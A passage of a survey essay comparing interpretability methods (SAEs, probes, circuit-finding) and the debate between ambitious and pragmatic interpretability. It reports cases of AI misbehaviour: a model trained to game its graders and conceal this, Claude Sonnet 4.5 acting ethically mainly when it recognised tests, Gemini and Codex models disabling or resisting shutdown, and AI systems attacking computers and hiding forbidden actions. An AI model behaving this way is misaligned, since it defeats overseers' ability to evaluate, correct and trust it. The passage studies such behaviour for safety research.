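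Even without superposition, neurons might not be the right units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* shows that a neuron can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. Suppose two units store two features along the directions (1,1) and (1,−1). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't overlap, but each unit changes with both. A researcher who studied one unit at a time would see a mixture of the two features, and would have to look along the two diagonals to separate them.

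### Curved representations

A direction can be the wrong unit too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text, found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions.)

A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. Suppose a model stored each count n along one direction, as n·v with v of length 1. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them, so for a line limit of 60 it would score a count of 40 at 2,400, a count of 60 at 3,600 and a count of 80 at 4,800. The score keeps rising past the limit, and the head can't tell when the two numbers match. Now place the counts around a circle with N positions:

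h(n) = (cos(2πn/N), sin(2πn/N))

h(i)·h(j) = cos(2π(i − j)/N)

This score is highest when i and j are equal. If the head's weights also rotate one of the vectors by k positions, the score is highest when the count is k characters short of the limit, when a line break may soon be needed. Claude's attention heads use the same method, although its curve is more complicated than a circle. Several heads with different offsets together indicate how much room is left on the line.

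An SAE describes such a curve with a series of entries, each active on one stretch. Each entry may be accurate, but the list doesn't show that the stretches are in order or that a rotation moves the model from one to the next. Straight-line steering can also move the model off the curve. On the circle, adding the direction (0,1) to (1,0) gives (1,1), which lies outside the circle and corresponds to no count. Rotating (1,0) by a quarter turn gives (0,1), a state the model does use.

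Curved representations are evidence against the idea that every concept is one direction, but people may still be able to understand them. According to a comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, whether features are linear and whether people can interpret them are separate questions. A model could store information in a complicated shape that people can understand, or along a straight direction that no one can interpret.

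### Measurements that could decide

An explanation can use several of Marr's levels at once, so it can include both "the network computes XOR" and "h2 has an output weight of −2". But neurons, SAE features and curves are alternative descriptions of the same numbers, and researchers with limited time have to choose which to study.

Researchers could compare units and levels by how well explanations that use them predict the effect of an untried intervention. Several groups could each explain the same behaviour using their preferred units and commit to their explanations in advance. An independent group would then change the model or its input and score each explanation by the gap between the predicted and actual change in the output.

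The choice of interventions could easily bias a test of which unit explains a model best. Removing single neurons favours an explanation in terms of neurons, and moving the model along a curve favours one in terms of curves. A fair test would include changes that aren't defined by either unit, such as rewording the prompt, deleting the smallest weights or training the model a little further. It would also limit the length of the explanations, because otherwise the full list of weights would always score best, even though it explains nothing.

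Circuits would be harder to compare with other units of explanation because researchers don't agree on where one circuit ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes this lack of a clear account of computation in networks as the central problem, though other theorists have treated it as a detail.

Researchers have started to make practical comparisons, at least for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled training examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. That is a respectable result for units that needed no training, though steering well doesn't require a correct explanation.

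The inputs used to test an explanation matter as much as the interventions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. On ordinary text, a description such as "responds to the Titanic" may add little, since anyone can see that the passage is about the Titanic. The post therefore proposes testing explanations on nonsense, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

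## How the methods compare when given the same task

Many people use interpretability tools to detect harmful requests, change a model's behaviour or find out what is wrong with it. They don't need a complete explanation. The schools' third disagreement is over whose tools do these jobs best.

Most papers compare a new method only with others of the same kind, so they can't show how the different kinds compare. Since January 2025, several groups have tested rival methods on the same models and data, with the same scoring, and have added simple baselines such as asking the model in plain words.

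In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda drew a rule of thumb from such tests. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses when investigators don't know what is happening inside a model, but they do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when investigators already know which concept to detect or change.

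### AxBench: 500 known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model, using 500 concepts from published descriptions of its SAE features. For each concept, a language model helped produce 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. In the detection task, each method scored new passages for the concept, and some passages used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, each method had to make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

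A second language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

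| Method | Origin | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Baseline | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Baseline | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | Representation analysis | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Representation analysis | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Representation analysis | 0.940 | 0.098 |
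| SAE feature chosen by its description | Mechanistic interpretability | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | Mechanistic interpretability | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Baseline | 0.914 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | Feature attribution | 0.426 | not tested |
| Gradient times input | Feature attribution | 0.246 | not tested |

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but was worse than the SAE at steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept in a model's activations is not necessarily one the model uses to produce its output.

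Choosing the SAE's features by labelled examples instead of their published descriptions removed most of its deficit in detection. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions were partly responsible, since the automatic system that wrote them often names individual words and misses abstract ideas. But even the better-chosen features only matched a classifier that counts words, so much of the detection task evidently didn't require looking inside the model.

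The attribution methods scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. Reversing the ranking from gradient times input would have given 0.754, better than the SAE feature chosen by its description. The attribution scores therefore contained some information, and the poor result may come from how the experiment turned them into a detector. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on a hidden layer and used attribution to divide its output among the tokens, but attribution was designed to answer a rather different question.

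Prompting easily outperformed the other methods at steering the larger model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) calls this baseline somewhat unfair because developers train models like Gemma to follow instructions. Prompting is the right comparison for someone who just wants a poem about baseball, but it is less relevant to an investigator whose model may be hiding something, since that model might not follow the prompt.

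### Better choices of SAE features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the wrong features were used for steering in AxBench. Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but this text may not resemble what the model writes when the feature is amplified. One Gemma feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another was not most active on words for hair, yet amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

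They therefore amplified each feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the feature's associated words became. Keeping only features with a large effect raised the AxBench steering score for the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. The layer 31 score was higher than that of every steering vector Wu and colleagues had tested at that layer, but lower than the 1.072 for prompting.

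Selection explains only part of this gain. At layer 31, the original SAE score was 0.140, and Arad and colleagues got 0.387 before removing any features, so about three-quarters of the improvement must have come from other differences in procedure. At layer 20, selection accounted for about 70% of the improvement. Each concept in AxBench also belongs to one SAE feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average, while the competing methods were scored on all 500 concepts.

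Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. If a feature was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each one. On several forums, the SAE features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

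However, LoRA was scored only on the original concepts, not the new ones. Prompting scores rose with the new labels, probably because the concepts were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Leaving out the test of a feature's effect on the output made little difference, so features that matched the tags well usually also steered the output towards them.

Choosing which features to steer with remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, from August 2026, compared several ways of ranking features and found that adding more top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering. Past some point, features with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

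Anthropic used a test of this kind when it reported a modest gain from ranking a feature's connections. Given three to five features that looked alike, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the one that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the connections improved its score from 0.446 to 0.355, which is still closer to guessing than to perfect. The test had only ten groups of features.

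### Probes under difficult conditions

One might expect SAEs to help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. It compared probes trained on up to 128 SAE features with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations.

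The study tested whether adding SAE probes to the methods available to a practitioner improved the final result. It simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on separate validation data and then uses it on the test data. Choosing the method on the test data would have exaggerated any advantage.

With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. SAE probes gave no improvement on average when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. They did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the researchers corrupted some of the labels, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

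A feature that seemed to stand for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a small advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a way to learn which tokens to use, and the share fell to 8.7%. A post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

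The study tests SAEs only as inputs to classifiers, and an SAE could fail at this but still be useful for something else. The restriction to 128 features also matters, because probes generally improved with more features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on new datasets. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat it in capitals.

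A linear probe on the activations scored over 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data but did not transfer to the new prompts as well as the probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The extra chat training reduced this gap to 0.039.

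The linear probe's score was so close to perfect that SAEs could have scored lower but could hardly have scored higher. The experiment also covers only one concept in one model. The lie detectors discussed earlier did well on their first tests too, then failed when the true answer broke a formatting rule.

The SAEs did reveal a flaw in the experiment's data. An early version used harmful instructions from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, and only the harmless set contained questions. One of the best SAE features for separating the two sets turned out to respond to question marks. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe as well.

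### Locating circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares mechanistic methods in two competitions. In the first, methods had to find the connections a model uses for a task. The tasks included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The four models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

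To test a circuit, they replaced activations outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. They measured how well the circuit preserved the model's preference for the right answer:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the contrasting answer, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the contrasting answer is "John", and m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully replaced model and 2 for the circuit. Then f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The final score is the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

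The last column of the table shows how well each method ranked the true connections above the others in a separate small model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit. In this column, a higher score is better.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
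| Plain attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Similarity between connected parts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The first four columns cover only the sentences about Mary and John, but attribution patching with integrated gradients also did best on average across all the tasks. This result is partly a success for feature attribution, where integrated gradients originated. In *MIB*, the method follows gradients between two versions of the prompt to estimate how much each internal connection matters.

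Exact patching should in principle be more accurate than an estimate of it. But it did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it is so slow that it ran on fewer examples. It also measures one connection at a time, so its results may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

On the model with the known circuit, the method that performed best overall did no better than one that only checks whether the output of one part resembles the input of another. That simpler method had found poor circuits in the language models. So a method can be good at finding circuits that reproduce behaviour without being especially good at identifying the connections a model uses. One small model is not enough to rank the methods on how well they identify those connections.

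The second competition was to find where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers scored most variables with the interchange test. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Multiple choice: position | Science questions: position | City: country | Addition: carried digit |
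|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with the algorithm (DAS) | 77 | 74 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected single dimensions | 66 | 69 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole activation vector | 46 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it was trained to succeed at the same kind of swap that the benchmark used to score it. The comparison between single dimensions and SAE features is fairer because the same procedure selected both, and the SAE features scored lower on all four variables. Mueller and colleagues call the single dimensions "neurons", but they are entries in the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Goodfire calls readable. This result therefore neither supports nor weakens Goodfire's claim.

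Later entries improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Discarding those connections improved circuits for the Mary-and-John task on Llama, but on multiple-choice questions it produced a circuit further from the full model than plain attribution patching did, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

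Only three teams entered the circuit competition, and only one entered the other competition. That team did well using nonlinear methods to read variables from the activations. Such results should be checked with the random-network controls described earlier.

### Hidden behaviour

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditing game removes that advantage. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it.

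Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to avoid admitting this. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden goal. A fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed to find it.

The successful teams could search the training data, which contained documents about the flaws, as well as study the activations, so their success is not clear evidence for the value of access to internals alone. With only four teams, skill and luck could also have affected the result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, and they did help in this game. But the game did not test whether a team with the weights and no training data would have beaten one that could only ask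 the model questions.

Sheshadri and colleagues designed a larger test, *AuditBench* (2026). It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, so the tools could be compared on many more cases than human teams could handle.

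Overall, the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used a second model to write varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases. Some tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but did not help the agent reach the right answer. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well this agent used each tool, and a human expert or a better agent might get more from the internals. The researchers also planted every behaviour, and behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find.

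### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A real audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one of the most useful results for simple methods. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team compared a model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. They subtracted the difference, a simple vector, from the model's activations while it took alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat this vector.

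The audit had no known right answer to measure the methods against, because nobody knows how often the model would have misbehaved in real use. The method that produces the highest rate therefore isn't necessarily the most accurate. Subtracting a vector can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to whether it treats the situation as a test. Still, the rise from 0% to 8% shows that the original result depended on the model's internal state and was not a safe basis for trusting the model.

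### How well Nanda's rule holds

The evidence supports Nanda on detecting known concepts. Linear probes beat SAEs in AxBench, in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests and in DeepMind's, although the gap in AxBench was only about 0.02 with good labels.

The rule is less reliable for steering. In AxBench, the difference of means beat the SAE on only about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and the direction from a linear probe did worse than the SAE. In later work with better-chosen features, the SAE beat the difference of means, although on a selected group of concepts. Training a direction to steer doesn't guarantee that it will steer well. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 did well, but a vector trained only for steering had the lowest average score, 0.026. Prompting had the highest.

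The claim that SAEs help with unknown concepts rests mostly on individual successes, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found it with an ordinary probe too, since the one they ran over 2.8 million tokens of other text was most active on punctuation. *AuditBench* is also evidence against the stronger claim that SAEs are the best tool for finding unknown behaviour.

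Another of their examples suggests that it may matter less whether the concept is known than whether anyone has reliable labels for it. In a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, a vote by three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. The probe was trained on the faulty labels, while the SAE had learned its features without them.

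### What a fair test would need

No comparison described here includes all four schools. AxBench comes closest, covering attribution, representation analysis, SAEs and prompting, but it includes no neuroscience-inspired method. Researchers could add a localiser, which selects units by comparing their responses to two kinds of input, to either AxBench or the mechanistic benchmark with little extra work.

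A benchmark needs several kinds of question as well as every school, because a single question can make one school look best. In the four-case network, removing one input at a time shows how to reverse the answer at (1,1), and a probe can detect that both inputs are on, but only the algorithm predicts the output for the new input (2,0).

A fairer test could use models with planted behaviours, as auditing games do, and compare how well each method helps researchers find the part of a prompt that triggers the behaviour, detect the behaviour on new prompts, predict what the model will do after a specified internal change, and remove the behaviour without harming other abilities. For neuroscience-inspired methods, the test could also include predicting which abilities a lesion will damage.

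Each team would need the same labelled data, computing time and hours of human work, and the organisers would have to count the resources used to train an SAE. They should give some teams the weights without the training data, to separate the effects of these two advantages, which the 2025 auditing game combined. Baselines should include questioning the model, reading its outputs and counting words, with as much effort spent on improving them as on the new methods. Some of the models should have no planted behaviour, because otherwise an investigator who always finds something suspicious would score well.

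## Complete understanding or tools for particular problems

A competition of this kind would reward any method that finds a hidden trigger, even if nobody understood the rest of the model. Mechanistic researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Some want a complete account of how a network works and expect useful tools to follow from it. Others start with a problem, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, and use whatever method solves it.

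The choice also affects how much the mechanistic school has in common with the other three. Probes are of limited use to a researcher who wants to trace every step of a computation. But a researcher who wants to detect when a model is lying will readily use them, and may end up doing much the same work as someone in representation analysis.

Barez and colleagues compare the goals, assumptions and trade-offs of six research orientations, including "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the research. Some of these can be combined. For instance, automation could speed up both a complete description of a model and a search for one fault.

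### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, argued for trying "to fully understand how neural networks work" in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post from December 2025.

Gao's first argument is an analogy with debugging a program. A programmer can make the program print messages, but each gives only a little information, and together they can mislead. With a debugger, the programmer can see what is happening inside the program and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Experiments on a model's outputs are like the printed messages. They help least when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is cooperative or that it is only pretending to be.

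The second argument is about how long a solution will last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, will probably look very different from current models. Gao compares a safety method that nobody understands to broken software that works again after someone changes a few settings at random, and that may stop working at any time. People who know why a method works can better predict which changes would break it.

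Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. One test replaces a model's activations with those predicted from the explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This creates an incentive problem, because few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a stricter test but may look no more impressive than an older one.

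As evidence of progress, Gao cites the circuit that researchers found in 2022 for sentences like the one about Mary and John. It contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. The sparse models handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, since OpenAI trained the sparse models to be simple, and Gao concedes that random neurons in them are much harder to read than those in the published circuits. The next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, which might help researchers learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

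Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Eric Ho, puts more weight on engineering. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", but they had no tool for tracing that impression to a change inside the model. Ho wants to give engineers such tools, and eventually to let them design a model's internal mechanisms.

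Ho is optimistic partly because researchers have access to the model's computation, and "Whatever is happening is right there in the computational graph". The microprocessor study is a reason not to rely on access alone. A better reason for optimism is that the field is young. Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, so many ideas were probably still untested. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view, but Ho admits that success is not guaranteed.

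Time is short for a programme of this size. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that nobody can stop AI's progress but people can influence the order in which things happen. Ho thinks it matters that people understand models before superintelligent ones are widely used.

### Why absence is hard to prove

A company about to release a model would like to know that the model has no hidden motive to cause harm. If a good detector finds such a motive, the company has learned something definite, but a negative result may mean either that the motive is absent or that it is of a kind the detector can't detect.

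Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive. Their detector never raises a false alarm, and it catches 95% of the motives that resemble those in its tests. If every possible motive were of that kind, silence would lower the chance to

0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose that half of the possible motives are unfamiliar and that the detector misses all of them. Its overall miss rate is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525, and silence lowers the chance only to

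0.10 × 0.525 / (0.10 × 0.525 + 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

Making the detector perfect on familiar motives would reduce this only to 5.3%. The share of unfamiliar motives matters much more, and nobody knows what that share is.

One extra unit in the four-case network shows what a full account can add:

h3 = ReLU(a + b − 5)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 10·h3

In the four original cases, h3 is always zero, so a probe cannot find it and removing it does not change the output. At the new input (3,3), h1 is 6, h2 is 5 and h3 is 1, so y is 6 and the answer is "yes". The original network outputs −4, which means "no".

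Anyone who reads the weights will notice h3 and can also prove that the original network contains nothing like it. If s = a + b, the original network's output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s when s is above 1. The original network's answer is therefore "yes" only when s is between 0.5 and 1.5, for any inputs.

The proof works because it covers every unit. A commenter on Gao's post argues that nobody could do the same for a large model. To be certain of any answer about the model, a person would have to show that no hidden structure in it overturns that answer, and a human mind cannot hold that much detail. Ambitious researchers could settle for well-supported answers without certainty, but the commenter sees little reason to call that work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

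This is a good objection to promises of a guarantee. An account of 99% of a model leaves 1% that could contain something like h3. Partial coverage still has some value, because researchers can at least measure how much of the model remains unexplained, whereas a detector's test score does not show how many motives the detector would miss.

People can also monitor the model while it runs instead of trying to prove absence. A monitor that looks for unusual activity might catch h3 the first time it becomes active. That would be enough for a chatbot whose reply the system can block, but less reassuring for an agent that could do serious damage before anyone responds.

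### Google DeepMind's change of course

Four days before Gao's post, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarized him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Under the new approach, a project begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Future models aren't available to study, so the researchers pick a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. For open-ended projects, they allow themselves about two weeks of exploration before looking for a proxy task.

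They also try simple methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They develop something new only when these fail.

Their example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The instructions warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before the model had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers investigated without using any tool that examines the model's internals. They read its reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

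Nanda and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, models now show behaviour that safety researchers used to discuss only in theory, so there are real cases to work on. Second, reverse-engineering had disappointed them. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by reconstruction error. The scores improved over the first six months, but the team learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation, because nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error meant. They learned more from practical tests such as the comparison with linear probes, in which SAEs did worse than the team had expected.

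They now suspect that networks have some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The field's successes have come from studying the clear structure. If so, researchers can do a lot of useful work without explaining the tail, although an ambitious researcher would worry that the tail contains something like h3.

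The post redraws the boundaries of the team's work:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering and monitoring |
| Doesn't use them | Reading written reasoning, varying prompts | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top left box and now accepts work in any box except the bottom right. Much of the added work is representation analysis, and some requires no access to a model's activations.

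A proxy task can still test understanding. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack like this but didn't do it at the right times. So they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would have been unlikely if their explanation were wrong.

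### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey says the interpretability team's main goal used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted actions.

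Lindsey gives different reasons from Google DeepMind's, stressing how much present safety work needs interpretability rather than presenting the old programme as a failure. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

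The decline in written reasoning weakens one part of the pragmatic case. The Gemini investigation was quick because the confusion was obvious in the model's written reasoning. If models write down less of what they compute, reading that reasoning, the easiest method on the list, will fail more often, and researchers will have to look inside the model. They may not need a full account of the model, but a reading of the activations is harder to check without written reasoning to compare it with.

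Anthropic still does basic science. The update also covers how training generalises and how to describe a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction. The global workspace study is work of this kind, and it draws more on neuroscience than on the older plan of listing every component.

Another example is a tool called an NLA, which describes a model's activations in ordinary language. According to a paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, NLAs revealed that a model suspected it was being tested, though it had not said so. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the 2025 auditing game. These agents found the root cause of its misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and did so without the training data that the human teams could search.

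### Proxies that drift

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. The probes that ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths failed in a similar way.

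Their remedy is to keep attacking the proxy and to replace it when it no longer tracks the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the change of direction, objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice when that happens. The objection is sound, because the goal concerns future models and nobody can check a proxy against it directly until those models exist. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

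The ambitious side also relies on proxies. Reconstruction error was a proxy for understanding, and in the 2024 work on SAEs, for example, researchers improved a number without knowing what it meant. Gao expects to find flaws in the ambitious tests too, and to replace them. But failure is usually easier to see on a practical task.

Lindsey's team reduces the danger by using objective tasks mainly as a final check. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Choosing vectors by how much misbehaviour they produced would have ruined the audit, because its purpose was to measure the rate of misbehaviour. The researchers needed to optimise only for suppressing test awareness.

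### Tools that work for unknown reasons

The same audit illustrates Gao's complaint about fixes that nobody understands. The vector that Lindsey's team subtracted might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of the test. In that case, the intervention would have caused the bad behaviour, and the original result could have been right. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, but they call it an important possibility to rule out. To do so, researchers need to know more about the vector than how it affects the score.

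The shutdown experiment has a similar weakness, because Nanda and colleagues' explanation for Gemini may be correct but of little help with other models. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, since they have no access to those models.

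They reply that looking inside a model doesn't by itself make research rigorous. Both kinds of method can mislead, and researchers get reliable answers by trying to disprove their ideas and combining evidence from several sources. Many circuits reproduce the same behaviour in GPT-2, which supports their point.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the two aims cannot share a programme, because researchers who judge their work by both will end up pursuing the practical one. Its example is the NLA, a tool that describes a model's activations. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts that the model never had. These are serious faults in a monitor, but they matter less to an investigator, who can treat the description as a lead and test it by changing the model or the prompt.

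Another commenter on the DeepMind post worries that a generation of safety researchers has given up on breakthroughs like Newton's and Darwin's, and doubts that either man could have explained in advance how his theories would be useful. The post answers the charge of giving up with "Maybe?" and accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Its claim is about what the next person to join the field should work on. Researchers enjoy basic science, so Nanda and colleagues expect it to attract more people than its value justifies.

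There is some evidence that understanding models can have unplanned benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. This supports curiosity-driven research, although the discovery improved models' capabilities, not their safety.

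### Results that would favour each side

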